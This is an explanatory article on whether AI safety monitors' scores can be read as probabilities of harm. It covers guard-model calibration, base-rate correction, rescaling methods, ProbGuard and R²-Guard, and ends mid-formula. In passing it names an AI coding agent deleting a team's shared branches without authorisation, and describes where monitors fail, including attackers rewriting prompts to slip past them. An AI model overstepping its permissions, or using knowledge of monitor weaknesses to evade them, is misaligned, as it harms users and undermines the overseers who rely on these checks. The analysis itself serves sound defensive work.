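# Exact probabilistic reasoning and the risk estimates of AI safety monitors

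## When a monitor's score is a probability of harm

A safety monitor is a program that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions and signals possible harm. The AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run such monitors on live traffic, according to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Most monitors give each case a number, called the score. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI model that runs commands on the user's behalf, to clean up old branches in a code repository. The agent proposes to delete a batch of them from the server that the whole team shares. (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident of this kind.) The monitor scores the action 0.9, and the operator can block the command, let it run, or pass it to a person.

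Whether a score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the deletion would do harm depends on how the monitor produces the score, how its scores have compared with outcomes, how rare harmful actions are where it now runs, and what its developers counted as harm.

### How monitors produce their numbers

Guard models are language models that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. They do not output a probability directly. The user of the model takes its raw outputs, called logits, for the two label words and normalises one against the other. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula, which for two labels is

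p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

The result lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but it measures how likely the model is to output one word rather than the other next. A score near 0 or 1 can still be unreliable. In all nine guard models that Liu and colleagues tested, average confidence and accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

Other monitors are general-purpose language models prompted to give a rating. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), such monitors read the full record of an office agent's work and scored it from 0 ("no concerns whatsoever") to 10 ("certain harmful or misaligned behavior"). A score of 9 on this scale does not mean that nine in ten records with that score are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent trajectories, runs the same model repeatedly on the same trajectory and counts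 how often the verdict is "malicious", which measures the frequency of that verdict rather than the probability of harm.

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Undercurrent* (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations of GPT-2, an old, small language model, using 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Logistic regression is designed to fit probabilities, so the probe's score is perhaps the closest of these numbers to the probability of harm that the operator wants, but it is fitted to a setting where half of all comments are toxic. Other activation monitors are not designed to fit probabilities. The score in *AERIC* (2026) is a weighted sum that is not constrained to lie between 0 and 1. It adds a signal of coming hazard to a measure of drift from safe behaviour and subtracts a signal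 that the conversation still looks bounded, all smoothed over time.

Rule-based checkers may not produce a graded score. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fixed list allows harmless tools such as file search. A classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on riskier actions, then reasons at length only about those it flagged. An operator who wants a probability from such a system has to estimate it from the system's error rates.

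Papers in this field also use "calibrated" in another sense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers as calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on a set of real chatbot conversations, which means that the researchers adjusted the alarm threshold until the classifiers refused that share of the conversations. This determines how often the classifiers refuse, but not what probability of harm a score of 0.9 represents.

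### Calibration and ranking

In the statistical sense, a monitor is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives the probability p, a share p turns out harmful:

P(harm | score = p) = p, for every p that the monitor uses

A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. It plots the stated probability along the horizontal axis and the observed share of harmful cases along the vertical one. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal; points below it mean that the monitor overstates the risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the N cases into bins of similar score and computes

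ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, h_b the share of them that were harmful, and s_b their average score. (Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to a model's confidence in whichever label it chose, and to how often that label was right.) The result depends on the bins, since over- and underestimates inside a wide bin cancel out. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid hand-picked bins by fitting the non-decreasing curve that best matches the outcomes.

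The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the true probability of harm is q and the monitor states p. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

No forecaster can remove the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call this property propriety.

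AUROC, the most common figure in papers on monitors, measures neither of these things. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated, stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Squaring every score, or rescaling them all to lie between 0.90 and 0.99, therefore leaves AUROC unchanged.

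Five invented cases, one of them harmful, show how far the measures can part.

| Case | Outcome | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | harmless | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE (ten bins) | | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
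| Brier score | | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Monitors A and B put the cases in the same perfect order, but A scores every case above 0.9, so an operator who blocks anything above 0.5 would block all five. Monitor C has no calibration error but is useless, because it gives every case the base rate, the overall share of harmful cases. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* with the example of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day.

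The Brier score penalises both faults. It decomposes into miscalibration, minus resolution (how much the observed frequencies differ from score to score), plus the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcomes. For all three monitors the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A and B also have a resolution of 0.16, which cancels the uncertainty, so the gap between their Brier scores (0.69 and 0.01) is entirely due to miscalibration. C has neither miscalibration nor resolution, so its Brier score is 0.16.

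A's miscalibration hardly matters to an operator who only needs a threshold. With enough labelled cases, the operator could set it at 0.96 and make no errors. Flores and colleagues note that a monitor can support good decisions at one threshold while being miscalibrated everywhere else. Calibration matters when somebody uses the number itself, for instance to weigh it against the harm of a wrong block, to combine it with a second monitor's output, or to apply it to traffic with a different share of harmful cases.

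Summary measures are also misleading when harm is rare. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.001 and an ECE of 0.001, which both look very good. Prati and Johari (2026) show in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that averaging the squared error separately over harmful and harmless cases removes its dependence on the base rate. For the monitor that always outputs zero, the average is 1 over harmful cases, the worst possible value, and 0 over harmless cases, the best possible value.

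### Correcting for the base rate

Even a calibrated 0.9 belongs to the data on which somebody calibrated it. Developers often use sets in which half the cases are harmful, because a set with one harmful case in a thousand would teach the monitor little. To move the score elsewhere one needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds of harm after the score = likelihood ratio × odds of harm before the score

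A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more frequent that score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In data where half the cases are harmful, the odds before the score are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9. Where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

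Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor gives a score of 0.9 to 9% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Then 9 harmful and 999 harmless actions receive that score, and an operator who blocks them all stops 111 harmless actions for each harmful one.

| Score, calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability if 1 in 10 is harmful | if 1 in 100 | if 1 in 1,000 |
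|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe a correction of this kind for classifiers in general in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It adds the same constant, here about −6.9, to the log-odds of every score. This does not change the ranking of the scores, so AUROC cannot be used to detect that a monitor's probabilities reflect the wrong base rate.

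The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that only raises alarms. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, which again gives a ratio of 9. If 8% of queries are malicious, only 44% of its alarms are correct. Claude Code's auto mode has a much higher ratio. Anthropic reports that the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 200. If we assume that one in 1,000 of the actions it examined were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would stop a dangerous action. This estimate is loose because the detection rate is based on only 52 cases.

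Skipping the correction for the base rate can lead to large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's results on three pools of data. In two pools, nearly everything was a true case, and on average 95.5% of the detector's alarms were right. In the third, the base rate was 10.5%, and 18.3% of the alarms were right. Bayes' rule with the correct base rate predicted 17.7%.

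All of this assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that harmful and harmless cases each look as they did in the calibration data. Flores and colleagues defend the assumption for many medical uses, where a disease produces much the same signs wherever it occurs and only its frequency varies. It is harder to defend for AI monitors, because people who want to get past a monitor rewrite harmful requests until they look harmless. This changes the scores of harmful cases, so the likelihood ratio in the formula no longer holds. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on classifying the risk of mass shootings, gives an example from outside AI safety. A classifier found none of the highest-risk cases in a new data source, and correcting it with that source's true base rate still recovered none, because the features it relied on carried no signal there.

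The inputs to the correction can also be wrong. If only 70% of the calibration cases that scored 0.9 were harmful, the likelihood ratio is 2.3 and the corrected probability is 0.2%. The base rate is also hard to measure when harm is rare. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a person who labels 1,000 random cases has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. The base rate also changes along a chain of monitors. When a second monitor receives only the cases the first one flagged, a much higher share of them are harmful than in the traffic as a whole.

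### What "exact" can mean

The figure 9/1,008 is exact in the sense that it was calculated without approximation. Researchers who promise exact probabilities of harm use the word "exact" in at least three ways.

Exact inference calculates a probability from a model's stated assumptions without approximation. Suppose a model classifies a message as unsafe if it is violent or encourages self-harm, gives these probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability that the message is unsafe is then exactly 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If every message that encourages self-harm is actually also violent, the correct probability is 0.3. If the two never occur together, it is 0.5. More decimal places would not correct the error in either case, because it comes from assuming independence.

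Exact Bayesian updating distributes belief over a stated list of hypotheses. Suppose an operator considers two: the agent is sound and takes a suspicious step in 1% of tasks, or it is faulty and takes one in 20%. The operator gives the second hypothesis a prior probability of 1%. After one suspicious step, the odds that the agent is faulty rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, and the chance of a suspicious step in the next task is 4.2%. But if the real agent behaves well until it finds an opportunity worth taking, updating will not reveal this, because that hypothesis is not on the list. For a neural network, exact updating also requires computing the posterior over its weights, meaning the probabilities of the possible weights given the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe this posterior as intractable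 for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it.

The remaining sense is an exact finite-sample guarantee on an error rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) derives one for false alarms. The rule takes the scores of 59 independent harmless tasks and raises an alarm only for scores above the highest of them. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of new harmless tasks from the same distribution will set off the alarm. The guarantee fails only if all 59 scores missed the top 5% of the distribution, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the 59th power, just under 5%. The method is attractive because it needs no model of harm. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from labelled examples, offer related guarantees.

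Such a guarantee limits false alarms on harmless tasks, so it would hold even for a monitor that never catches anything. It does not give the probability that a flagged task is harmful. If one in 1,000 tasks is harmful, and the monitor flags 80% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones, a flagged task has a 1.6% chance of being harmful. An operator who reads "95% guaranteed" as "95% likely to be harmful" overestimates that chance by a factor of about sixty.

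Any system that claims a firmer probability raises three questions: whether its calculation is exact, whether its inputs are right, and whether its model fits the world. The calculation behind the corrected score of 0.9% is exact. Whether its inputs are right depends on whether the original score of 0.9 was calibrated and whether the true base rate is one in 1,000, and labelled data could settle both. Whether the model fits depends on whether harmful actions still look as they used to, which is difficult to establish before the harm has happened.

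### Which event counts as harm

A monitor's score can be a probability of harm only if "harm" is defined as an event, which requires deciding who labels it, over what period, and for what unit. Gao treats a claim about a monitor as a contract that must specify these things and others, including the population used for calibration. The choice of unit alone can change the false-alarm rate. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per action and the alarms are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-action tasks.

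Labels come from people or from other models. In the data behind the *Undercurrent* probe, a comment is toxic if its crowd toxicity score is at least 0.5, so the probe estimates how a crowd would judge a comment rather than how the comment affects anyone. For *PreAct-Bench*, people judged whether an agent's early, innocent-looking steps would lead to an unethical act. Their agreement averaged 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When labellers disagree that much, a monitor can be calibrated to one labeller's judgments and visibly miscalibrated to another's.

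*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitor's score unusually explicitly, as the probability, estimated after the first few words of a reply, that the finished reply will be unsafe. The target for this estimate is the share of 16 continuations from the same point, each up to 512 tokens (word fragments) long, that a judge model labels unsafe. The event being predicted is therefore that the judge objects to something within 512 tokens, so harm that appears later or that the judge misses does not count. With 16 samples, the estimate of a true 50% risk is typically off by about 12 percentage points. The paper's Brier scores compare predictions with this estimated risk instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The unavoidable error of q(1 − q) for a true risk q therefore largely drops out, which makes the scores lower than ordinary Brier scores would be.

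The period a score covers matters as much as who judges the harm. *PreAct-Bench* cuts each trajectory off before the first openly unethical step and asks for a prediction. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26 on its accuracy measure (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect), against 0.91 for people. The guard models' developers had trained them to recognise harmful text, and the shortened trajectories did not yet contain any. Even a well-calibrated probability that text is harmful is a poor estimate of the probability that harm will follow.

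For agents, the definition of harm also depends on authorisation and severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported on sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each session on the severity of the harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm, counted as an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A lower severity cut-off would have defined a different event with a higher base rate, which would have changed every probability computed from it. For the agent trying to delete the old branches, a score of 0.9 might be the probability that the deletion is irreversible, that the user meant only local copies, or that a colleague loses work. A monitor calibrated for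 one of these events may not be calibrated for the others.

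## Safety classifiers whose confidence was checked against outcomes

Labelled cases can show whether a guard model's score behaves like a probability. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested this for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, but researchers still find the same faults in newer models and use the same corrections.

### The 2024 measurements

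The scores came from the logits for two label words, and only the difference between the logits matters. If z is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", the score is

p(unsafe) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so z is the log-odds of the "unsafe" label. A difference of 2.2 gives a score of 0.9, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. Once a model labels its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by widening the difference, whether or not the model is that accurate on new text. This is one reason to expect scores that are too extreme.

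The measurements fit that expectation. On one large test set, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100% for three guard models: the first and third versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and WildGuard, an open model trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on models' responses, from another guard model, MD-Judge. WildGuard's ECE varied widely between datasets, with 4.4% on a set of 100 hand-written harmful requests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data, so a single figure for its calibration would mean little.

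Liu and colleagues also used prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past a model's safety training. WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8% on these, but its ECE was 34.9%. If all these prompts are harmful, the F1 score means that WildGuard flagged about 87% of them, and even complete confidence in its wrong verdicts would add only 13 points to the ECE. The other 22 points would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. This would hardly affect an operator who blocks all prompts scored above 0.5, but one who blocks only those above 0.9 would let through many attacks that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

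Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. When WildGuard judged replies to attacked prompts, its ECE was 9.2% for one chat model (Qwen) and 37.3% for another (Koala). These figures are rough because each is based on only about 60 replies. Still, an operator who replaces the monitored model should probably not assume that the monitor will remain as well calibrated as before.

### Rescaling the score

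The usual corrections change only the guard model's score, not the model itself. They are easiest to compare by their effect on the log-odds z.

| Method | New log-odds | What it needs | Can it move a case across 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | labelled cases, to fit T | no |
| Platt scaling | a·z + b | labelled cases, to fit a and b | yes |
| Contextual calibration | z + c | the model's score for a blank input | yes |

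**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one number T. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. To find T, one takes labelled cases that played no part in training and picks the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) recovers z from the score itself, as log[p/(1 − p)], so an operator does not need the logits. (This fails if the system has rounded the score to exactly 0 or 1.)

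How much temperature scaling helps depends heavily on where the labelled cases come from. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts about sensitive topics, and used it on all their test data. On responses, this lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. On prompts, ECE changed little. They then fitted T for three versions of Llama Guard on just 100 cases from the same source as the test data. The first version's ECE on prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% with XSTest.

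Hu (2026) had more success in *Safety-Flag*, where the labels used for fitting came from the same benchmarks as the test items. He took about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each one. He fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. For Mistral-7B, an open model, it fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

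Temperature scaling can lower a model's calibration error without changing which items it flags. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst model in that comparison, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. The best temperature for it was about 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Scaling reduced its ECE from 36.8% to 11.8%, mostly by moving its scores toward 0.5, and the model still flagged the same harmless items. The temperature is also fitted to one exact prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", another model, OLMo-2-7B, went from flagging 3% of the harmless items in one benchmark to flagging 73%.

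**Platt scaling** adds a second number, b, that shifts all the log-odds up or down. With a = 1 and b = −2.2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.1. These values correct for a move from data in which half the cases are harmful to data in which one in ten is. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling keeps the ranking of the cases the same as long as a is positive.

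*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) splits the labelled cases into ten parts, fits the two numbers, a and b, on nine of them by maximum likelihood, and applies the result to the tenth. It repeats this for each part, so that no case influences the correction of its own score. If the score was already calibrated, the ideal fit is a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the score unchanged.

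Platt scaling assumes that a straight line in log-odds can correct the error. For cases where a straight line doesn't fit, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points to isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function of any shape but needs more labelled data to avoid fitting noise. Platt scaling also has trouble with small samples. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), researchers found in 2005 that it may introduce errors for random forests when the calibration set is small. Liu and colleagues did not try Platt scaling on their guard models. It cut the ECE of *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor for agents that use tools, from 8.5% to 1.3%, measured on only 128 examples.

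**Contextual calibration** needs no labels. One gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and reads off its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Any preference it has there must be a bias, the reasoning goes, so one divides each label's probability on real inputs by its probability on the blank one and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. A real prompt that scores 0.3 for "unsafe" therefore becomes

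(0.3 / 0.095) / (0.3 / 0.095 + 0.7 / 0.905) ≈ 0.80

This correction adds a constant to the log-odds, as b does in Platt scaling, but the constant comes from one blank input instead of from outcomes. Liu and colleagues found modest gains on prompts for five of six models, the largest being a drop in ECE from 22.9% to 20.0%. The ECE of the sixth, WildGuard, rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and a prompt it scored as 1% likely to be unsafe ends up at 67%. Its corrected ECE was 0.2% or less on test sets with only harmful prompts, but 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, where most prompts are harmless. On responses, the method made calibration worse for seven of the nine models.

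A blank message is harmless, so a high "safe" score for it may be correct rather than biased. Contextual calibration seems best suited to an operator with no labels, and even then the WildGuard result is a reason for caution.

### Newer guard models and judges

Later guard models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven benchmarks held out from the training of its own guard model. The table gives averages for some of these. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors most.

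| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but does worse on all three measures. A monitor that always output 0.5 would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, less than half of Llama Guard 4's, so Llama Guard 4 must make some errors with extremely high confidence. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE was among the higher ones.

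LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves, computes its score in a different way. It hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the message is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe messages are equally common, Bayes' rule makes σ(s) the probability that the message is unsafe. For any other base rate, one first adds the log-odds of that rate to s. But the two likelihoods are estimates from three random choices of hidden words, and the developers also trained σ(s) directly against the labels. The same model did worse at classification when it predicted the label directly, but the published comparison of the two modes does not cover calibration. It is therefore unclear how much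 of the better calibration comes from the likelihood ratio, and the lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one point of ECE.

Calibration gets much worse when the input has an unfamiliar format. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on records of agents' actions and on cases where the operator supplies the policy. Every model had an ECE above 30% on at least one such benchmark. For the coding agent that proposes to delete shared branches, this matters more than any average ECE over chat messages.

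The paper's remedy is to train on several versions of the same case, using 1,000 cases turned into prompts, replies, conversations and agent records. During training, a penalty applies when the model's confidence in one version exceeds the average probability it gives the correct label in the others. Underconfidence is penalized less because a person can still review an uncertain case. On the unfamiliar formats, the trained model's ECE was 35 points lower than that of the small Qwen3Guard model it started from. On ordinary prompts and responses, it was about the same. The training target rewards consistency between versions, but a model can be consistent without its confidence matching observed frequencies. The measured improvement is therefore better evidence for the method than the argument behind it.

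Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reran the reasoning of one such guard and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. An operator who ran this guard many times on the same input and used the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a graded score would therefore mostly get 0 or 1.

Researchers also use general language models as judges of other models' output, often in place of human labellers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this overconfidence as established and proposes correcting it with probes on the judge's activations. A correction fitted on one judging task may not work on another, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to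 Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether it does. These weaknesses carry over to any monitor that learns its probabilities from a judge.

### ProbGuard: the risk of a reply in progress

The measurements so far concern text that already exists. ProbGuard, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates the risk of a reply that a model has only begun to write. After k tokens, its target is

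C = P(J(R) = 1 | x, S)

where x is the user's prompt, S the state of the reply after those k tokens, R the finished reply, and J a judge that outputs 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. Nobody can compute this exactly, since the number of possible continuations is astronomical. Huang and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the exact average over all possibilities with the average over a random sample, here the 16 judged continuations described earlier.

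Doing this for every reply in live use would be far too slow, so they train a second model to predict the result. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens and then picks one. ProbGuard uses the 50 most probable candidates instead of only the token picked. It looks up an embedding for each candidate, which is the list of numbers its own network uses to represent a piece of text, and averages the 50 embeddings, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. If the next word is "Sorry" with a probability of 60% and "Sure" with 40%, ProbGuard receives a blend of both, while the usual input would contain only the word the model picked. Because ProbGuard converts every candidate to text first, it also works with models that split words into tokens differently, and it needs no access to their activations.

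Training minimises the loss

−[C̃ log Ĉ + (1 − C̃) log(1 − Ĉ)]

where C̃ is the share of unsafe continuations and Ĉ is ProbGuard's prediction. For a fixed C̃, the loss is lowest when Ĉ equals C̃. It is also linear in C̃, so random errors in the 16-sample estimates cancel out on average, and with enough data the best prediction is the true C. Coarse targets slow the training down but do not bias it.

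Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on replies by three open models to 1,000 other prompts from each of the same three collections. The 13 baselines included guard models, monitors that check a reply as it appears, probes, and language models that state their own confidence. After ten tokens of replies by Qwen3-8B to prompts from a collection called PKU, the results were:

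| Monitor | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.0141 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-stream, the best baseline here | 0.1151 | 9.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.1521 | 15.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.4007 | 42.0% |

Across the nine combinations of model and collection, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 80% lower than the best baseline's, and its average ECE was 72% lower. It had the best Brier score in all nine, though in one a probe called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against 9.9%). In a separate test, ProbGuard stopped most attacks within the first ten tokens.

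The Brier score of 0.0141 is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128 in the same setting, and their figures imply that sampling noise alone would give even a perfect forecaster a score of about 0.005. The rest of the score corresponds to a typical error of nine percentage points in ProbGuard's risk estimates.

### What the ProbGuard results depend on

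Most of the baselines were built for a different task. A guard model classifies the text it receives, and ten tokens of a reply rarely contain anything unsafe. Its rating may also depend on the prompt rather than the reply. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 empty replies to classify, and it rated them 63% safe on average after a safe prompt but only 16% safe after an unsafe one. When every prompt is suspicious and the model under test often refuses, such a guard will greatly overstate the risk, which may be why Llama Guard 3 did so badly here.

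A fairer comparison would first apply Platt scaling to each baseline, with the same 16-continuation targets as labels. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison or how well the baselines rank the cases, which would show how much rescaling could achieve. They did train a version of ProbGuard that receives only the words actually written. Its Brier score in the setting above was 0.0159, and its ECE of 1.8% was better than the full version's. It therefore achieved about 98% of the full version's improvement in Brier score over Qwen3Guard-stream without the probability-weighted input. That input helped more with replies by Llama 3, but training on the right target appears to matter most.

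The judge is a more serious problem, since the same judge model, CalibEval, labels the continuations for both training and testing. On 1,000 replies with human annotations, it caught 94.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If these rates also hold for the sampled continuations, a true risk q appears as

0.058 + 0.886 × q

A reply that always ends safely then gets a target of about 6%. ProbGuard learns this offset, which improves its test score. The offset depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5 flagged 41% of the replies that the annotators had marked safe, so a true risk of 10% would appear as about 47% with GPT-5 as the judge, compared with 15% under CalibEval. (GPT-5 may be applying a stricter standard than the annotators, in which case the two judges measure different events.) *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a correction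 requires a set of cases labelled by both people and the judge. One uses these to estimate the judge's two error rates, then solves the equation for q. This corrects an average but not necessarily a single case, because a judge that misreads one continuation will often misread the other 15 in the same way.

Mathematics avoids this problem because one can check the final answer. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimates from a partial chain of reasoning whether the answer will be correct. At each step, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of a new observation, such as the model's confidence or a phrase in which it corrects itself. With only a numerical score as the observation, the method had a better Brier score than a calibrated moving average in all nine main settings, but in eight of them it was worse than the best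 simple baseline at ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones. A large gain in Brier score, such as ProbGuard's, can therefore come without any improvement in telling good cases from bad.

The prompts also limit the result. ProbGuard's target is conditional on the prompt, so in principle a change in the share of harmful prompts should not affect it. But a model trained only on harmful prompts could not learn the risk after ordinary ones, which make up most real traffic. The target also depends on the operator's sampling settings. The 16 continuations are sampled at a temperature of 1.0 (this temperature controls the randomness of the output and is unrelated to temperature scaling). If the operator always picks the most probable token, only one continuation is possible, so the risk is either 0 or 1.

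Finally, 16 continuations provide little information about small risks. When the true risk is one half, the sampling error is about 12 percentage points, which is tolerable if the operator only wants to know whether a reply is likely to go wrong. But if all 16 continuations are safe, they rule out only risks above about 17% at 95% confidence. A reply with a one-in-1,000 chance of ending badly yields 16 safe continuations 98% of the time, so it can hardly be distinguished from a reply with no risk. Ruling out a risk above 1% for a single reply takes 299 safe continuations in a row, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If ProbGuard gives 1,000 replies a risk of 1%, pooling their 16,000 continuations can show fairly precisely whether their average risk is 1%, but not which replies are the dangerous ones.

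## R²-Guard: combining harm categories by logical and probabilistic rules

A moderation service often returns several scores for one message, such as 0.6 for self-harm and 0.1 for violence, but the operator needs one probability that the message is unsafe. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) combines such scores using logical rules. Existing classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, supply a probability for each harm category and for the overall label "unsafe". A Markov logic network then combines these into a single probability of "unsafe". The network is a list of weighted rules about statements that can be true or false. It gives a combination of truth values a higher probability when the total weight of the rules it satisfies is greater.

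R²-Guard has 52 rules. The 35 direct rules each link a category to the overall label, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". The other 17 are indirect rules, which relate categories to each other. For example, "self-harm intent" implies "self-harm" and excludes "self-harm instructions".

### The formula and a small example

Suppose there are n statements, namely n − 1 categories and "unsafe". An assignment μ makes each of them true (1) or false (0). Kang and Li give every assignment the factor

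F(μ) = Π_i [p_i μ_i + (1 − p_i)(1 − μ_i)] × exp(Σ_j w_j · 1[μ obeys rule j])

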